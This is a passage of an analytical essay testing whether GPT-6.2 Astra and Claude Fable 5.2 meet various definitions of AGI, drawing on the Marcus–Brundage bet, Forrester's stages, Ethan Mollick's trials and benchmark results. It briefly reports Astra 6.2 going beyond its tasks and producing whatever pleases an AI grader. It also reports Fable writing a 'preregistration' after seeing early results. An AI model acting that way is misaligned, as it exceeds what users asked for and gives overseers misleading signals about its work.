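| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Untested; a legal software firm praised Astra in OpenAI's announcement |
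| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description | Expert | Untested |
| Write a book that could win a Pulitzer Prize | World's best | Untested |
| Write a screenplay that could win an Oscar | World's best | Untested |
| Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | World's best | The Navier–Stokes proof, by another model |
| Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check | World's best | Astra's translation of that proof |

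The rules are fairly generous. Ten completely separate programs wouldn't count, but developers may put a reasonable amount of money and work into adapting a system to each task, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's time. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on progress in robotics. A panel of judges will decide.

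None of the ten tasks has been officially met, since the bet runs until the end of 2027. The Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as saying on launch day that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. The video game and proof tasks look closest to being met. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't include anything like a large commercial game, and an amendment to the bet requires proof successes on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. A generous judge might therefore count two of the ten tasks as met, while a strict judge might not count any.

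In January 2025 an early group of forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, which would be a fair bet only if his chance were 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Both promised to donate their stake to charity whoever wins. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus expected no single system to solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

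The pass mark of eight out of ten is very high. A system that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would score six, so it would still need two of the four tasks that only the most gifted people can do. A reader of the original post objected that writing prize-winning books or making Nobel-level discoveries goes well beyond AGI. If AGI required eight, almost every human would fail. But Marcus and Brundage said only that eight would be strong evidence for generality. They didn't say that a system with fewer can't be general, so Astra's low count doesn't settle whether it is general.

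### Forrester's verdict

In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester criticises Marcus for helping to write a definition of AGI and then shifting to the bet, parts of which look more like superintelligence. But the bet is ten months older than the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Marcus has, however, put his name to two very different standards.

Forrester had published its own standard in August 2025, defining AGI as software that pursues goals on its own across different fields by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. Forrester expects AGI to arrive in four stages: competent, independent, strategic and, perhaps, superintelligent. A competent system carries out related tasks over several days, notices gaps in its knowledge but doesn't reliably fill them, and improves its actions by criticising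 itself and using the information in its context.

Forrester thinks Astra just about reaches that stage. It builds tools, such as the Python libraries it wrote while playing ARC-AGI-3. It learns, but "the learning dies with the run". It collaborates a little by asking what a user wants, but it does this unreliably and doesn't adapt to someone's preferences over months as a colleague would.

It helps that Forrester wrote down its criteria a year before Astra came out, which neither Brockman nor Huang seems to have done. But the criteria don't fit together well. AGI is supposed to work across fields, while the first stage, competent AGI, only has to be effective "within a specific domain" and under close supervision. Such a system might be what Goertzel and Pennachin called narrow AI. Forrester's stages are more useful as a description of progress than as a reason to call the first one "general".

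Forrester's remark about learning matters more for the two-part definition. ARC Prize found that Astra developed its own shorthand for the rules of each game. In one game it used a compact code for the level, the direction a hub was pointing, and the lengths of various mechanisms. Huxiu reports that Astra didn't keep this shorthand afterwards and couldn't build on it in later tasks. A person who invented a good shorthand for one puzzle would probably use it for the next.

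This is partly due to the test, which runs each game separately. Astra might have reused its notation if the harness had let it keep its notes for the next game.

### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, used Fable 5.2 before its public launch in November and described the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He asked whether it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer, and answered "almost". He admitted that this standard leaves out most jobs, since they also involve dealing with people and physical objects.

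His hardware trial went best. He had a tiny USB keyboard with light-up keys and asked Fable to turn it into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for this. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob and joystick, and wrote six games that worked first time. This is a good example of adaptation outside a benchmark, though developers train models most heavily for programming.

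He then told Fable to start a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, and came up with prices and a marketing plan. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced this work. Fable estimated a 20 to 40% chance of success.

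He stopped the experiment before the business opened, partly because he worried that it would charge people for something poor. So he tested whether Fable could plan a business, but not whether it could run one. He suspects it would need a few hours of human help a week. An AI-run shop in San Francisco shows what can go wrong without that help. Huxiu reports that it fell behind on its rent, approved staff leave carelessly and lost $62,000 in four months. Older models must have run the shop for most or all of that time, since it opened well before Astra and Fable 5.2 came out.

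The scholarship trial involved a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick wanted an enjoyable website to teach people about the poetry. Fable covered all 35 major works on the reading list and annotated poems with what Auden had written about them elsewhere. Neither Mollick nor other AI models found major factual errors. But the first version was a dull fifteen-week course with tests, and when Mollick complained, Fable made a childish game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of the poems' rhythm and word choice without considering what Auden had said about them.

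Fable fixed each problem within minutes of hearing about it, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself. Of the four steps of correcting an error, it failed at noticing and did fine at changing its approach. Mollick wonders whether this was a difference in taste or his own failure to explain what he wanted. Either could be true of the bell game, but he had asked at the start for something fun, and a new employee would probably have realised that fifteen weeks of tests weren't fun.

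For the research trial, Mollick asked Fable to find an unanswered question about entrepreneurship, gather data and write a paper. It found that company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity showed no comparable change, which suggests that cheap registration attracts companies that don't do much. Mollick thought the work was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students.

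The paper was also 182 pages long, because Fable added a new analysis after every criticism and never cut anything. He had told it to preregister the study, which means putting the hypothesis and methods on record before seeing the results. But Fable kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after it had earlier results. Neither he nor anyone else had fully checked the findings.

These trials come from one user, Mollick, who chose the tasks, seems to have tried most of them once, and gave none of them to a human expert for comparison. He reads business plans for a living, so his judgement of them is valuable, but he can't tell from one keyboard how often Fable would succeed with other keyboards. He also doesn't report checking weeks later whether Fable had learned not to write boring websites.

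### Other evidence up to December

Astra looked less exceptional in independent tests than it did at launch. Live Science reports that it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, no better than Sol, and dropped in the company's ranking for workplace tasks from 44 occupations. But it made things up less often, at a rate of 51% on Artificial Analysis's test compared with 92% for Sol. OpenAI's figures for the same two models were 4.2% and 12.2%, so the tests measure different things. Artificial Analysis's test is harder, which makes it more relevant to an employer who plans to leave the model unsupervised for a week.

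OpenAI also changed some of its figures after the launch. Astra's published rate of made-up answers went from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back again. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University suspect that OpenAI repeated its tests with slightly different settings to look for the best scores. This is less of a concern for ARC-AGI-3, which outsiders ran. According to Diario TI, OpenAI warns that its results may differ from what people see in ChatGPT, which uses different instructions and tools.

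In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did even better on unfamiliar games. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review from the end of that month, says the model can solve extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants. It also says the model tends to go beyond the task and is good at producing whatever an AI grader will like. Most of the reactions in the review were negative, and Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models nice to work with. These are users' opinions, not results from a controlled test, but a newer model can evidently be better at adapting to games and worse at understanding an ordinary request. The okay-everywhere bar requires both abilities.

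### Five definitions applied to Astra

This table covers the September version of Astra. For the two-part definition, S is the remote work an ordinary adult could learn to do acceptably in about three months.

| Definition | Evidence | Verdict | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Untested: no AGI score for Astra | None possible | All ten, including memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero |
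| *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues) | Attempts a wide range of work; excellent at mathematics | At least "Emerging"; "Competent" not shown | Rank among skilled adults on most cognitive tasks: untested |
| OpenAI's charter | 72.6% at operating a computer, 59.3% at office tasks, 41.4% at automating processes | Not shown | Share of all paid work that it does better than people: untested |
| ARC Prize's | More efficient than the typical successful player in small games | Not shown, as ARC Prize itself says | Most human skills outside those games: untested |
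| Two-part definition | Adapts and learns within a game; weaker than Sol at customer support | Not shown, and doubtful | Finding its own errors in half-finished work: untested. Keeping a lesson for a week: untested |

OpenAI's definition is hard to apply using benchmark scores because the charter requires a comparison with people. OpenAI reports that Astra completes tasks on OSWorld 2.0 in about 40 minutes, compared with 75 for Sol. That is useful progress, but Sol is another model. Similarly, a score of 41.4% at automating processes could be better or worse than an office worker's.

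For the same reason, these scores don't prove that Astra fails the okay-everywhere bar. To show that, a tester would have to find a kind of ordinary remote work that a new employee can do and Astra repeatedly can't. There is good reason to expect that such work exists, since even the later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was inconsistent on the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam. But nobody has given Astra and a group of new employees the same three months of training and compared their work.

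Fable 5.2 gets the same verdict for somewhat different reasons. It had the best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, and Mollick's keyboard shows that it can adapt to real equipment too. But it repeatedly failed to notice problems that were obvious to the person who had given it the work, and no one has tested whether it keeps what he taught it.

### Choices that reverse a verdict

Several of these verdicts depend on a single choice by the judge, most clearly the one under *Levels of AGI*. Astra is AGI if an "Emerging" system already counts, as Agüera y Arcas thinks, but if AGI requires the "Competent" level, as Legg thinks, nobody has shown that Astra qualifies.

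Memory kept by the harness affects two judgements about Astra. With the Provider Adapter, Astra can play unfamiliar games as efficiently as the people who solved them, but with the Standard harness it can't. Counting this memory has a smaller effect on whether Astra meets a requirement for lasting learning. If only changes to the weights count, Astra fails immediately, because its weights normally stay fixed while customers use it. If notes kept by the harness also count, it might pass, but this would have to be tested.

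Including physical tasks has the opposite effect and turns an open question into a clear failure. If S contains loading a washing machine, Astra alone fails because it has no hands. Giving it a robot probably wouldn't help, since even GPT-6.2 Astra failed at the laundry in November's simulated robot test. OpenAI's charter is less strict, requiring only *most* economically valuable work. But if that includes building, nursing and cooking, a model without a body can't do a large share of it.

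Forrester can say yes to Astra while the letting agent should say no, because Forrester's competent stage allows for close supervision and the letting agent wants to leave Astra unsupervised while she goes on holiday. If she stayed in the office and checked everything it sent out, Astra might be acceptable at most of her work, and she could reasonably buy it on that basis. But she would then be doing the noticing and remembering herself, and nobody has yet tested Astra on those parts of the two-part definition.
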